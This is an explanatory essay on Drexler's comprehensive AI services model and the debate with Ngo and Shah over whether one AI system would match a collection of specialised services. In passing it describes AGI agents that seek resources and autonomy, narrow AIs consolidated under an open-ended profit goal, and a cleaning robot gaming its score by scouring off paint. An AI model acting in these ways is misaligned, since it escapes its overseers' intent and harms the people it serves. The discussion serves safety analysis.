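# Comprehensive AI Services and Unified AGI: Will Any Single System Exceed Humans Once AI Collectively Does?

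## How AI could exceed humans collectively before any single system does

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do, unlike AI that only plays chess or reads X-rays. Most discussions picture AGI as one machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that general intelligence could instead belong to a large and growing collection of AI systems, each doing its own job, even if none of them is general by itself. He called this model comprehensive AI services (CAIS).

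Suppose one AI system diagnoses illness better than any doctor, another drafts contracts better than any lawyer, another proves theorems better than any mathematician, and so on for every kind of mental work. Collectively, these systems would exceed humans at all of it. But the contract system might be hopeless at diagnosis, and the theorem prover might be unable to write a letter. A person would then still beat any one system at most things, so no single system would have exceeded humans. Could this happen, and if so, how long would it take one system to match the whole collection?

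### Two thresholds

The collective threshold is the point at which, for every cognitive task, some AI system or combination of systems outperforms humans. The single-system threshold is the point at which one AI system outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Reaching the collective threshold does not imply that any system has reached the single-system threshold, because different systems may outperform humans at different tasks.

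In symbols, let p(s, t) be the score of system s on task t, and let h(t) be the human score on that task. Then:

- Collective threshold: for every t there is an s such that p(s, t) > h(t).
- Single-system threshold: there is an s such that, for every t, p(s, t) > h(t).

If a single system beats humans at every task, then for each task there is a system that beats them, so the collective threshold cannot come later than the single-system threshold. It can come earlier, because different systems could beat humans at different tasks without any one of them beating humans at every task.

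The single-system definition requires AI to exceed humans at nearly every task, while the collective definition requires every task. A system that beat humans at everything except judging perfume would therefore meet the first definition, but if no other AI could beat humans at that either, AI collectively would not meet the second. The proof holds if both definitions use the same list of tasks, with the same few odd ones removed. That seems fair, since "nearly" is meant to keep a handful of odd tasks from determining whether a definition is met.

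The lag is the time between AI systems collectively exceeding humans and a single system doing so. It is zero if the system that completes the collection's coverage also exceeds humans at every task by itself, and it never ends if no single system ever does. The lag can't be negative, because any single system that exceeds humans is part of the collection. Logic alone doesn't settle how long the lag would be, so the dispute is about its length.

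### Three systems and three tasks

To illustrate the gap between the thresholds, suppose humans score 60 on each of three tasks and three AI systems have the following scores.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Above 60 throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60 | 60 | 60 | |
| System A | 90 | 40 | 50 | No |
| System B | 30 | 80 | 45 | No |
| System C | 50 | 55 | 70 | No |
| Best AI score | 90 | 80 | 70 | Yes |

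The best AI score on each task is above 60, so these systems have crossed the collective threshold in this small example. None has crossed the single-system threshold, because each beats humans at one task and loses at the other two.

Whether a system has crossed the single-system threshold depends on its worst result relative to humans, not its average. System A averages 60, the same as the humans, but scores below them on two of the three tasks. System C is closest to the threshold, with a largest shortfall of 10 points, compared with 20 for A and 30 for B. C also has the lowest peak score of the three. A specialist can keep improving at its specialty without getting any closer to the threshold.

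The collection's smallest lead over humans is C's 10-point lead on task 3. This margin of +10 is the minimum over tasks of the maximum over systems of p − h. The best single system's margin is the maximum over systems of the minimum over tasks of p − h, which here is −10. A max-min can never exceed the corresponding min-max, so this restates the earlier proof in terms of the sizes of the margins. The lag lasts until some system, perhaps C or a new system, raises its worst margin above zero.

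If 60 in the human row is the score of the best person at each task, then three different people probably earned those three scores. The physicist Anthony Aguirre observes in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* that no human performs at top expert level on essentially all cognitive tasks, and that only a large collection of experts combined would. A machine that crossed the single-system threshold, measured against the best person at each task, would therefore have a breadth that no person has ever had.

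### Coverage and coordination

In the table, the collection wins because its members are good at different tasks. For each task, a user or a piece of software picks the best system and ignores the others. The systems never exchange anything, so any task the collection can do, one of its members can do alone. The collection adds only the choice of system, which the user or software has to get right.

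Coordination can let AI systems exceed humans on a task where coverage fails. On a fourth task, humans might again score 60 while Systems A, B and C score 40, 45 and 50. Coverage fails because the best system is still 10 points short. But if A proposes a solution, B looks for mistakes in it and C rewrites it, the joint result might score 70. Because the definition of the collective threshold counts combinations, successful coordination can bring that threshold forward. It also blurs the comparison between collective and single-system performance. A customer who buys A, B and C behind one interface may reasonably think of the package as a single system, so the length of the lag depends partly on what counts as one system.

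Drexler imagined a coordinated pool of AI systems that could together carry out research in physics and medicine, discuss with people whatever task they wanted done, design spacecraft and self-driving cars, and automate the development of the next generation of AI. He thought it natural to call such a pool general. Coordination matters because a task like designing a spacecraft takes more than the single best expert. The work includes propulsion, structures, guidance and much else, and someone has to make the parts fit together.

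### Services, unified AGI and AGI agents

A service, in Drexler's sense, is an AI system that performs a task and delivers a bounded result using limited time and resources. His standard example is translation, where the service takes in a text and returns it in another language. The limits don't apply to the service's knowledge. Drexler thought that a superb translator might well draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, but would use all of it only to translate. Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) are a growing set of services that can together perform any task, including developing new services. Drexler (2019), in a set of workshop slides titled *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, said that comprehensiveness has the same role in CAIS that generality has in AGI.

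The AI researcher Richard Ngo had discussed the model with Drexler over several months and was sceptical of many of its conclusions. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) defined AGI as one unified system that can do nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as any human. Such a system can be called a "unified AGI". The definition concerns what the system can do, so a unified AGI need not have goals of its own.

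Drexler argued against a narrower target, the "AGI agent", which is a single, autonomous, self-modifying system that pursues open-ended goals in the world. In his slides, such an agent judges its actions by one global utility function (a numerical ranking of how good different outcomes are), seeks resources and autonomy by default, and improves itself. A service has a task objective and stops when the task is complete, while separate research and development produces the improved next version.

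A system that answers any question in any field at expert level, never alters itself, and does nothing between questions is a unified AGI by Ngo's definition but not an AGI agent by Drexler's. Drexler's claim that AGI agents "offer no compelling value" therefore doesn't apply to it. He even grants that agents which are artificial, intelligent and general "are surely useful", and counts them among the services. So part of the disagreement is verbal, because Drexler did not predict that broad systems would be useless, and Ngo's definition does not require a machine with ambitions.

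The rest of the disagreement between Drexler and Ngo is substantive. Drexler held that no particular service would need all of AI's competencies, and that broad abilities are best built by combining focused ones. Ngo thought that one integrated system would eventually perform better. He also expected the first strongly superhuman AGI to be agentlike and to pursue open-ended goals, which goes well beyond his definition of AGI. He worried that the fuzzy notion of "AGI" had been replaced by a fuzzy notion of "service", which makes sense for current software but may not for much more powerful AI.

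Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who also wrote about the report in January 2019, came to separate two questions that the phrase "AGI agent" combines. One is whether AI systems will be modular, with distinct parts and visible connections between them, or opaque and closely integrated. The other is whether they will be goal-directed, pursuing long-term ends, or only complete the task in front of them. Neither answer determines the other. Drexler's services are modular and not goal-directed, while his AGI agent is integrated and goal-directed. The tireless question-answerer is integrated but not goal-directed. A system could also be modular and goal-directed. Ngo described companies that gradually remove people from their decisions until a set of narrow AIs consolidates into one system with an instruction such as "maximise shareholder value". Its parts could remain modular while the whole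 pursued an open-ended goal.

Both thresholds depend on performance rather than goals, so a world could cross the single-system threshold without containing an AGI agent. A dangerously goal-directed system could also appear well before that threshold if its abilities were uneven but strong in areas that let it do harm.

### Superintelligence and the human yardstick

"Superintelligence" sets a higher bar than either threshold, though writers differ on how high. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave an early definition of it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost all fields, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Narrowly beating the best humans at every task would not be enough. Bostrom left the implementation open and explicitly allowed an ensemble of networked computers.

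However, Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community, even though they can do things that no individual can, because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. It is therefore unclear whether a set of AI services would meet his definition. A loose assortment of programs would fail for the same reason that the scientific community does. Drexler's coordinated pool has a conversational interface on its list of abilities and might qualify, if one is willing to call the pool an intellect.

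Ngo later proposed a stricter test, in which a superintelligence must do better than all of humanity could if everyone coordinated without help from other advanced AI. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* generalizes this test by defining a (t, n)-AGI as a system that beats any group of n humans working together on a task for time t. Ngo usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

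In the three-task example, whether AI crosses the collective threshold can depend on which humans it is compared with. Suppose that people who may work in teams score 75 on each task instead of 60. Systems A and B still beat them in their specialties with 90 and 80, but C's 70 on task 3 is now too low, so the collection does not cross the threshold. A claim that AI has passed humans is incomplete unless it specifies whether the comparison is with the best individual, a team or everybody, and how long they had.

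### How the dispute began

Drexler wrote his report in pieces, which he circulated as Google Docs between December 2016 and November 2018. He was largely responding to discussions among AI safety researchers, who at the time tended to equate advanced AI with a powerful agent. In practice, he saw an expanding set of capabilities in which agency was optional. Ngo noticed a parallel with Drexler's earlier career in nanotechnology, where he had advocated atomically precise manufacturing rather than self-replicating nanomachines. In both fields, he wanted to get the benefits of a technology from systems that resemble factories rather than living things.

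Drexler presented the model at a workshop in Puerto Rico on 3 January 2019, and replies to the finished report soon followed. According to the reading list in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, Shah published a summary on 8 January and Ngo published comments on 12 January. Peter McCluskey followed on 30 January, the economist Robin Hanson on 14 February and the blogger Scott Alexander in August. Ngo wrote his comments before reading Shah's summary, and later found he agreed with most of Shah's points.

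This exchange produced three positions on the lag. Drexler's is that the world never needs a unified agent. Services could do whatever such an agent could do, so the practical incentive to build one is weak. He thought somebody would probably build one anyway, unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to realise the dream of AGI. But he claims that the agent would arrive in a world that already had general, superhuman capabilities, and would add little to them.

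Ngo and Shah expected AI services to exceed humans collectively before a single system eventually did. In 2019 Ngo found it plausible that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single superhuman AGI existed. Deep learning (training large neural networks on data) might keep succeeding wherever data was plentiful without producing systems that could reason in general ways. For example, a system could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding law as they do. Ngo argued that unified agents would still eventually overtake the services, because they would have a more efficient internal structure and would work harder at improving themselves.

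Other critics doubted that there would be much of a lag. They argued that if services can do everything, they can help design a unified system, or someone can connect a planning service to a service that carries out plans and give the pair access to the rest. Drexler accepted part of this, writing that comprehensive services would lower the barriers to building AGI and that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. But he thought that AGI agents, unlike services, would require conceptual breakthroughs. The critics saw no reason why joining existing services should require a breakthrough, and if it doesn't, the lag would last only as long as it takes to join them.

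## How a collection of AI services could cover every task

Any fixed set of AI services will eventually lack one that somebody needs. Drexler's answer is that AI systems could also do the job of building new services. His account starts with services that each perform one task and adds a process that produces more of them on request.

### One bounded service

Developers have good reason to keep broadening the world knowledge in Drexler's translation service, since the texts it translates can be about anything. But however broad that knowledge becomes, the service's only task is still translation, and a programmer would still call it a function from strings to strings.

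Drexler's evidence came from Google's translation systems of 2016 and 2017. Google trained a neural network on tens of millions of pairs of sentences, and its output approached the quality of average human translators. Researchers then trained nearly the same network on twelve language pairs at once, without adding to its 278 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its translations were reasonably close in quality to those of the best models trained on a single pair. The network had similar representations for sentences that meant the same thing in different languages, and clearly different ones for sentences with different meanings. Drexler took this as a sign that it represented meaning in a form largely independent of any particular language. Translation was still the network's only task, even though it had learned something much broader than a dictionary.

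The example sentences, the score the network was trained to raise and the limits on computing time were enough to fix its task without a formal definition of translation. This matters for the rest of Drexler's account because people can rarely define formally what they want done. He also argued that training for both quality and efficiency keeps a system on its task, since computation used for anything else slows it down without improving the translation.

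### From a list of services to a general collection

Let S be the set of services that already exist, and let D be a development service that takes a description of a task t and returns a new service, D(t). The collection can perform t if some member of S or D(t) can. If D works for every task, the collection can eventually perform any task, even though S is always finite.

No single service has to be able to do everything. Shah, answering a question about his summary of Drexler's report, pointed out that the service that creates services could not edit a genome itself and would have to create another service that learned how.

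The collection is comprehensive only if D can build services for every kind of task that existing services don't cover. Drexler describes D as a pool of functions rather than one system. Different services consult clients, propose designs, implement them, optimise them and look for weaknesses. This is his reply to the objection that D might seem to be the system he says nobody needs, because it has to make sense of any request. Drexler thinks that the whole pool differs from the familiar picture of AGI mainly in terminology, in concreteness and in not assuming a single agent.

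Everitt, Kumar and colleagues diagrammed a simple version of such a collection in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019). Each service has its own objective, and one service's output can be another's input. For example, one service might supply a model of the world, another make plans and a third choose between the plans. The paper adds that the general framework allows services to develop and train other services. The collection is therefore not limited to a fixed list.

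### One request from start to finish

Suppose a water company wants to find leaks by listening to its pipes, and no existing service can do that. The company describes the problem in ordinary language, and an interpretation service turns the description into a task with definite inputs and outputs. The new system will take ten-second recordings from microphones on the pipes and return the probability of a leak near each microphone. The description will leave out some obvious preferences, such as not digging up a main road for a 2 per cent chance of a leak. Drexler expected AI systems to fill in such points with models that predict what people would approve of. The training material would include news, history, fiction and law, which contain many examples of what people do and how others judge it.

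The service would need to ask about other points, such as how many wasted digs a month the company would accept in exchange for catching small leaks early. Questions take up people's time, so a service shouldn't ask about everything. Drexler suggested that it should ask when it predicts that people will care about a choice but can't confidently predict which option they would approve.

A design service then proposes ways to build the detector. It might start from a network that already recognises engine faults by their sound, and choose a training method and a measure of success. Other services train several candidates on old recordings, labelled with what repair crews found when they dug. They test the candidates on recordings not used in training, while a separate critic looks for sounds that cause errors, such as pumps or heavy rain. If every candidate fails in the rain, the work goes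 back to the design stage, or to the company for more recordings. Drexler describes these stages as overlapping and repeating.

The company deploys the candidate that does best. The detector can report leaks but cannot close valves, because its design specifies which actions it can take. Crews record what they find at each site, and a monitoring service collects the results from every city that uses the detector. After a few months, the development services train a second version on the larger record, test it and use it to replace the first. Because these services do the development work, the detector does not alter itself or need to know how to build a detector.

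People can take part in any of these stages. Drexler expected their work to shift from technical implementation to describing what they want and judging the results.

### The argument that AI will automate AI research

Today people do much of the work that D would have to do. Drexler gives a three-step argument that AI will take it over:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
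2. The tasks in AI research and development that AI doesn't yet do are human tasks.
3. Therefore, advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all the tasks in AI research and development.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it depends almost entirely on premise 1. Drexler offers that premise as a hypothesis for people who take advanced AI seriously, without trying to prove it. Anyone who doubts that AI will ever do original science can reject it. But the safety researchers whom Drexler was answering already expected superhuman AI. If they accept premise 1, they should also accept that AI could automate ordinary research one piece at a time.

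Premise 2 assumes that research divides into tasks with nothing left over, though it looks true by definition because people do whatever AI doesn't. Designing a chip, writing a benchmark and searching for a better network design are fairly separate jobs, but noticing that an odd result matters more than the planned one may depend on having done several of them. Automation also creates work that no human has done before, such as checking thousands of machine-written experiments. A defender can call each of these things a further task and apply premise 1 again. This keeps the argument valid but makes premise 1 a much stronger claim than it first seemed.

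Even if both premises are true, they don't imply anything about timing. Drexler says his model assumes nothing about how quickly tasks will be automated or in what order. The last few tasks to be automated could slow down everything else. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the work a hundred times faster, and people do the other 10 per cent at the old speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 10 days of human work and 0.9 days of machine work, so research as a whole is about nine times faster.

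Drexler's examples, mostly from 2017, were of partial automation. AI systems searched for better network designs, training algorithms and settings, but people still defined the range of options to search. He expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. We would have to measure how far automation has gone since then, because we can't infer it from the argument.

### Improvement without a system that rewrites itself

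In Drexler's model, AI services improve one another without any of them changing itself. For example, one service discovers a better training method. Another uses that method to train a better designer of neural networks, and the designer produces a network that goes into the next version of the first service. This makes research faster. Shah calls the process recursive technological improvement, as opposed to recursive self-improvement.

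Drexler argued that a self-rewriting agent would be harder to build than a research process of this kind. It would need all the same abilities, and its builders would also have to integrate them tightly and make the result autonomous. Developing systems separately from their use also has practical advantages. The developer of a self-driving car can pool the experience of a whole fleet, which may come to millions of miles a day, and can use far more computing power for training than a single car needs for driving.

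Part of the distinction depends on where one draws the boundary of a system. Someone could draw it around the entire collection and say that the collection rewrites itself. Drexler accepts that "self modification" is a natural name for the process when new code automatically replaces old code inside what people regard as one system. The organisation still differs, because in his model a released version stays fixed and a new one has to pass tests before it takes over.

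### Learning and competence

Fixed versions are possible because a system can be good at a task without being able to learn. In people, skill and the ability to learn usually go together. Drexler observes that we call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, he could still solve hard problems, and we would still call him intelligent.

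This separation is routine in software. In reinforcement learning, a program improves during training by receiving numerical rewards for good results, but afterwards it can use its skills without the rewards. A new copy of the program has the same skills as soon as somebody downloads it.

A collection of services can therefore keep its ability to learn in the development process and its competence in the products. The leak detector doesn't have to learn anything, and the system that trained it doesn't have to be able to detect leaks. The distinction between learning and competence also counts against the idea that a sufficiently general learner would be good at everything, because even an excellent learning algorithm can't diagnose patients until someone trains it. Drexler adds that limits on time, information and computing power would keep any learner from mastering every skill, however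 good its algorithm.

Shah thought this missed the cases that worry safety researchers. Some systems keep learning while in use. Others may develop ways of planning that run separately from the training procedure, especially if they have external memory. An AI system can perform a task competently without continuing to learn, but only if developers build it that way.

### Matching tasks to services

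A collection of millions of services needs a way to match each task to the right one. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as points in the same space, so that finding a service for a task means finding a nearby point. Neural networks already turn images, sentences and products into lists of numbers, called vectors or embeddings, and training places similar items close together. Online shops match products to customers this way, and researchers have matched recipes to images.

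The most common measure of closeness in neural networks is cosine similarity. For a task vector q and a service vector k, it is

cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (‖q‖ ‖k‖)

where q · k is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖q‖ and ‖k‖ are the lengths of the vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

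Suppose the collection has three services, each with a two-entry vector. A request to translate a street sign in a photograph has the vector (0.8, 0.6). All the vectors have length 1, so the similarity is q · k. For the captioning service, that is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The last column of the table shows a different request, to predict from a molecule's written formula whether it is poisonous.

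| Service | Vector | Similarity to sign task (0.8, 0.6) | Similarity to poison task (0.6, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate text | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Caption photographs | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | −0.28 |
| Detect objects | (0, 1) | 0.60 | −0.80 |

If the collection requires a similarity of at least 0.9, the sign task goes to the captioning service. That service might work as it is, or it might need fine-tuning (further training) on street signs. Closeness predicts good performance but doesn't guarantee it. In this case, it may be best for one service to read the sign and pass the words to the translator. A search for the single nearest service would never find that solution, because something has to divide the task first and then look up a service for each part.

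No service is close enough to the poison task. The translator comes nearest, but its score of 0.60 is well below the cutoff. Drexler pictures services as tiles that cover a space of tasks, with larger tiles for broader services, and this task falls in a gap between them. The task then goes to a metalearning system, which can train new models on demand for some family of tasks. If no metalearning system is suitable either, the task goes to full research and development services, which can try out different designs, training methods and data sets. These backups cover more tasks than ordinary services but are slower and use more resources. Most of the extra time and resources go into the first use. Once the poison predictor exists, it has its own vector near (0.6, −0.8), so the next request of this kind can go directly to it.

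The search itself takes little computation. Drexler cites an algorithm that picks out 100 near neighbours from more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on one processor. Deciding how near a match must be is harder. Real embeddings have tens to thousands of dimensions, where two random vectors are almost always nearly at right angles. With 1,000 dimensions, their similarity is usually within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.60 would be a strong match, although it is a weak one in the table.

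The greatest difficulty is giving each task the right vector, which would have to reflect the subject, the kind of output, the acceptable delay and whether a mistake could hurt somebody. Drexler thought this was feasible because embeddings had worked for images, text, molecules and products. He also pointed to a Google translation model with 137 billion parameters, in which one component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few small "expert" networks out of thousands. The model is good evidence that software can match work to specialists, but weaker evidence about a collection of services, because Google trained the experts and the component that chooses between them together, while different developers would build many of the services separately. Drexler presented the idea as a direction for experiments, and thought the picture of tiles would be useful even if engineers found a better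 way to match tasks to services.

### Where the mechanism can break

The leak detector was an easy case. The company could say what it wanted, had old recordings to use as examples, had crews who could check the answers by digging, and could wait for the system. Many tasks lack at least one of these advantages.

Some tasks are hard to specify. A commenter on Shah's summary imagined asking the service generator for a robot that cleans cars, and argued that we have no idea how to tell what counts as a hole in its restrictions. A robot scored on how much dirt it removes, for example, might do very well by scouring off the paint. A model of human approval would probably catch that, because nearly everyone objects to ruined paint. But Drexler admits that criteria for approval may be intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. People disagree about what a good pension system would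 be, and a service that asks them clarifying questions won't make them agree.

Other tasks are easy to state but slow to check. Everitt and colleagues give the example of asking how to solve climate change so that the climate is healthy in 100 years. Developers can't wait a century to find out whether an answer deserved a reward, and following bad advice for that long would be very harmful. They describe one proposal in which two systems argue for rival answers and a person judges the debate. This lets training continue without the wait, though the person may still choose the wrong answer.

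A shortage of training data is a deeper problem for Drexler's model. In the discussion of Shah's summary, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone would build a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There are few past cases to learn from, and the next technology may not resemble them. A general-purpose reasoner might be able to make such predictions, but Dai noted that it could also replace many of the narrow services. The collection would then either lack this service or rely on something close to a unified AGI to provide it.

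Shah replied that he couldn't really say how to build the service. He was relying on AI's record of handling increasingly complex tasks, and on the possibility that hard questions break down into simpler ones AI systems can answer. That possibility is doubtful for Dai's example, since it is not obvious which simpler questions would reveal the effects of something unprecedented. Drexler acknowledged that neural networks at the time needed enormous amounts of data. He expected later methods to need less, because people can learn from single examples and AI research was making progress toward the same ability.

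Even if D can build a service, it may take too long or cost too much. Drexler calculated that a machine performing 10^15 operations a second could train the image and speech systems of the time in hours, and a translation system, which took about 10^21 operations, in weeks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that training from scratch for each task makes no sense when adequate performance takes 10^25 operations, which would take Drexler's machine about 300 years. The post recommends training one broad model and adapting it to each task with little compute. This would make developing services much faster, but many of them would be versions of the same general-purpose model.

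Developers can spread the cost of a service over everyone who uses it, but that doesn't help with a task that comes up only once. Some tasks also can't wait for developers to build a new service. If a chemical plant behaves in a way nobody has seen before, an experienced engineer can start reasoning about it at once. Unless existing services can together handle the problem, the collection may still be gathering data when the plant explodes. Whether AI has collectively exceeded humans at such a task therefore depends on how much time is allowed. The collection might outperform the engineer if both had a month, but not if they had only an hour.

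## Whether specialised services or one integrated system would perform better

A collection of services that could eventually perform every task might still do many of them worse, or more expensively, than one integrated system. Drexler expected the collection to do at least as well, while Ngo and Shah expected the integrated system to do better in the long run. In 2019 nobody had systems capable enough to test this directly, so they argued from how engineers build complicated products, how people divide work and how neural networks learn.

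A speech translation system could be modular (also called structured) or integrated. In a structured system, one part turns a recording into text, another translates the text, and a third turns the translation into speech. An integrated system might go straight from sound to sound, and its developers might be unable to tell which part, if any, handles the grammar. They would usually build it by end-to-end training, which means training the whole system on the final result instead of building parts to separate specifications and joining them.

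### What a unified agent would add

Drexler began with what people want from AI, such as a self-driving car, a proof, a spacecraft design or care for a patient. They care how good and reliable the result is, and how much time, money and effort it takes. Military competition, economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare don't in themselves require a machine with open-ended goals of its own. If services can deliver everything people want, a unified agent has nothing more to offer them.

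Ngo thought that researchers would lean toward a single goal-directed system even if another approach were equally good, because people think in terms of individuals with goals. That may be true, but it is only a reason to expect somebody to build such a system, not to expect it to perform better.

A better reason to favour a unified agent would be that it moves between tasks more fluidly than a set of services can. Drexler thought this intuition came from overlooking the machinery inside the agent. An agent that moves smoothly from chemistry to law must contain both competences, along with whatever selects and combines them. Calling these parts one agent doesn't make them easier to build. If someone assumes a breakthrough that gives the agent these abilities, Drexler can assume that services get it too.

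He also saw a practical drawback to unification. Engineers get reliable designs by comparing several proposals and having independent reviewers check them. A collection of different services can do the same, but a single system would have to review its own work.

CAIS is by definition as general as AGI, and it includes any service that coordinates the others and gives users one smooth interface. Drexler therefore held that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could do something CAIS could not has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, perhaps as unfeasible. But even if both can do the same tasks, one could still do them better than the other.

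In a discussion of the report with Shah, Wei Dai said that most of Drexler's argument supports the claim that AGI would be no simpler than a full set of services, which doesn't imply that AGI would be hard to build once the services exist. Apart from aligning the agent's goals, the only extra difficulty Drexler names is integrating the services into one autonomous, self-modifying agent. Dai asked why that would add much difficulty if someone could connect a planning service to one that carries out plans. Shah replied that Drexler probably wouldn't call the result an AGI agent, because no training process had directed the whole assembly toward one goal. If that is right, both sides accept that loosely joined parts can be general, but disagree about whether training them together would make the system better.

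### What optimisation leaves out

Drexler thought that the pressure for efficiency that keeps a translation system focused on translation would keep other AI systems narrow too. Vehicles are specialised for similar reasons, since a car built for racing can't carry a busload of passengers.

In symbols, suppose developers choose a system x to maximise

V(x) − λC(x)

where V is the value of its performance on the task, C is the computing resources it uses, and λ is the weight they give to those resources. An unrelated ability increases C and leaves V unchanged, so the best system won't have it. Drexler noted that the weight needn't match the market price of computing. Developers could set it higher in order to keep a system focused.

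This argument assumes that V covers one bounded task. If a company's product has to answer questions about law, medicine and plumbing, V will include all three, and the same optimisation will favour breadth. The argument also assumes that developers can tell which abilities are unrelated. Predicting what a person is about to do helps a self-driving car, but also a robot nurse and a negotiator.

The race car comparison may also be misleading. Extra seats slow the car on every lap, but software can hold an ability it isn't using. In the Google translation model with thousands of experts, most experts are inactive while the model processes a given fragment of text. Breadth still adds to training and storage requirements, but it need not slow each task in proportion.

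### Division of labour

Adam Smith observed that even pin-making goes better when workers specialise, and a modern company could not operate without specialists. Drexler gave the examples of organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations. Different people can learn these subjects at the same time because each depends little on the others. They can also work separately, since most of the information a chemist needs comes from other chemistry. Building and running a chemical plant requires someone to coordinate them, but the coordinator's knowledge overlaps only partly with theirs. Drexler thought merging the four jobs would bring little benefit even without the limits of human brains.

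*Comments on CAIS* points out that the only general intelligence we know of is a species of individuals who pursue open-ended goals, and Ngo took this as the natural first guess about AGI. He thought the guess was stronger if AI progress is more like evolution, a partly random search using a lot of computation, than like principled design. Drexler's counterexample is organisations, which already have superhuman competence. A company can design and build an airliner, but no individual can. Human society has both integrated minds and divided labour, so we can't infer from it how much one machine should do before it hands work to another.

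Shah suspected that people divide large tasks because no one has the mental capacity or the time to learn every skill. A machine that had mastered all of chemistry and accounting might not need a separate system for accounting.

Drexler's point about parallel learning is also weaker for machines than for students. A thousand processors can train a single network on chemistry and accounting at the same time by pooling their adjustments to it, so learning in parallel doesn't require separate learners. This doesn't affect his other point, that chemistry and accounting contribute little to each other. If that is true, combining them in one system would save little, though it might also do little harm.

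Drexler also had evidence that specialisation can appear without anybody planning it. The experts in Google's translation model all began with the same design, but during training they came to specialise in different peculiarities of grammar and meaning. The system's architecture allowed a thousandfold increase in capacity. Drexler expected the incentive to specialise to grow as tasks became broader and less connected. But Ngo could cite the same model as a case where a division of labour worked well because it emerged from training rather than human planning.

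### Tasks that do not divide cleanly

Ngo summed up his objection to CAIS as a dilemma: the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to ensure its safety, but the less powerful each service is, the harder it is to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent. The second half depends on how well difficult tasks can be divided among services.

Ngo's example was the essay he was writing, *Comments on CAIS*. For most of the time he spent on it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. He had formed this impression through conversation and reading, it drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and he revised it often as he wrote. He didn't see how services could divide up the understanding of a high-level idea. He also didn't see how one service that did all the understanding could work with a separate essay-writing service. The writing service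 would have to consult it for almost every sentence, and a sentence that came out badly might change the understanding.

Drexler thought that people who raise objections of this kind mistakenly start with a unitary system and ask how to divide it, whereas engineers start with components and combine them. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers has separate components for vision, planning, speech recognition and interpreting what people mean, and developers can improve each one before joining them. This argument is convincing for the car but less so for the essay, because nobody can name the components of understanding an idea.

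Drexler's example of a translation service suggests a better answer. A service can have as much knowledge as its task requires, so one essay-writing service could understand the whole idea and still stop when the essay was finished. But a service that understands any idea well enough to write about it could probably also teach it, criticise it and apply it, and so would have much of what a unified AGI needs. Ngo's example is therefore good evidence that some services would have to be very broad, but weaker evidence that the same system should write essays and design turbines.

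The same problem comes up when somebody has to combine services for an unfamiliar task. Ngo thought that an overseer service would need a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning and enough time to carry out and monitor complex plans. He guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too. In that case, as *Comments on CAIS* acknowledges, the disagreement is about how well such an overseer could compete with a unified one. Drexler's chemical plant example suggests that coordination is a fairly separate job, but Ngo's essay suggests that it sometimes requires understanding everything at once.

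### Designed interfaces and learned ones

Ngo objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module of an AGI does and how it communicates with the others, though he did not object to modules themselves. He thought systems built under this requirement would lose to systems that learned their own arrangement, because people aren't clever enough to understand how the best cognitive structures work.

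An interface can limit performance. Suppose a self-driving car has one part that watches the road and another that steers. Engineers design the first to send the second a list of objects with their positions and speeds. A cyclist glances over her shoulder, which suggests she is about to turn. The list has no entry for glances, so the steering part can't react to hers. End-to-end training would use steering errors to adjust the part that watches the road as well. That part could then learn to pass on whatever helps, perhaps in a form no engineer would have thought of.

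Let x be everything the camera records and f(x) the engineers' list. Let g be a steering rule that uses the list, and h a rule that uses the full recording. If E means the average over the situations the car meets, then

min over h of E[loss(h(x))] ≤ min over g of E[loss(g(f(x)))]

because using the list and then steering is itself one possible way to use the recording. The best rule without the list is therefore at least as good as the best rule with it.

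But in practice, developers can't simply use the best possible rule. They have to find a good one by training on limited data, and the search for h covers far more possibilities than the search for g. With the list, the steering part doesn't have to learn what a bicycle is. The car with this interface may be much better after a few hundred hours of driving but worse after a few million.

In emails to Shah, Drexler wrote that services could communicate through vectors that people can't interpret, and that developers could jointly fine-tune services that often work together. He thought it was enough to know roughly what each part can do. For example, developers can be confident that a vision system can't prove theorems, even if they can't read its internal representations.

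Ngo replies, in effect, that requiring each part to have a known job is already demanding. If any useful computation could count as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be a service too. The dispute is then about whether the best way to divide a hard task produces parts whose jobs people can name. That seems likely for seeing and speaking, where engineers have been naming the parts for decades, but much less likely for Ngo's example of understanding an idea.

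### Shared faculties and sparse links

Even when tasks are clearly separate, people use most of the same mental faculties for most of them. *Comments on CAIS* concludes that if many services need similar faculties, unifying the services would probably be more efficient. Suppose that each of three services needs 10 units of training to reason in general and 2 more to learn its own subject. Training them separately takes 36 units, while training the general reasoning once and sharing it takes 16.

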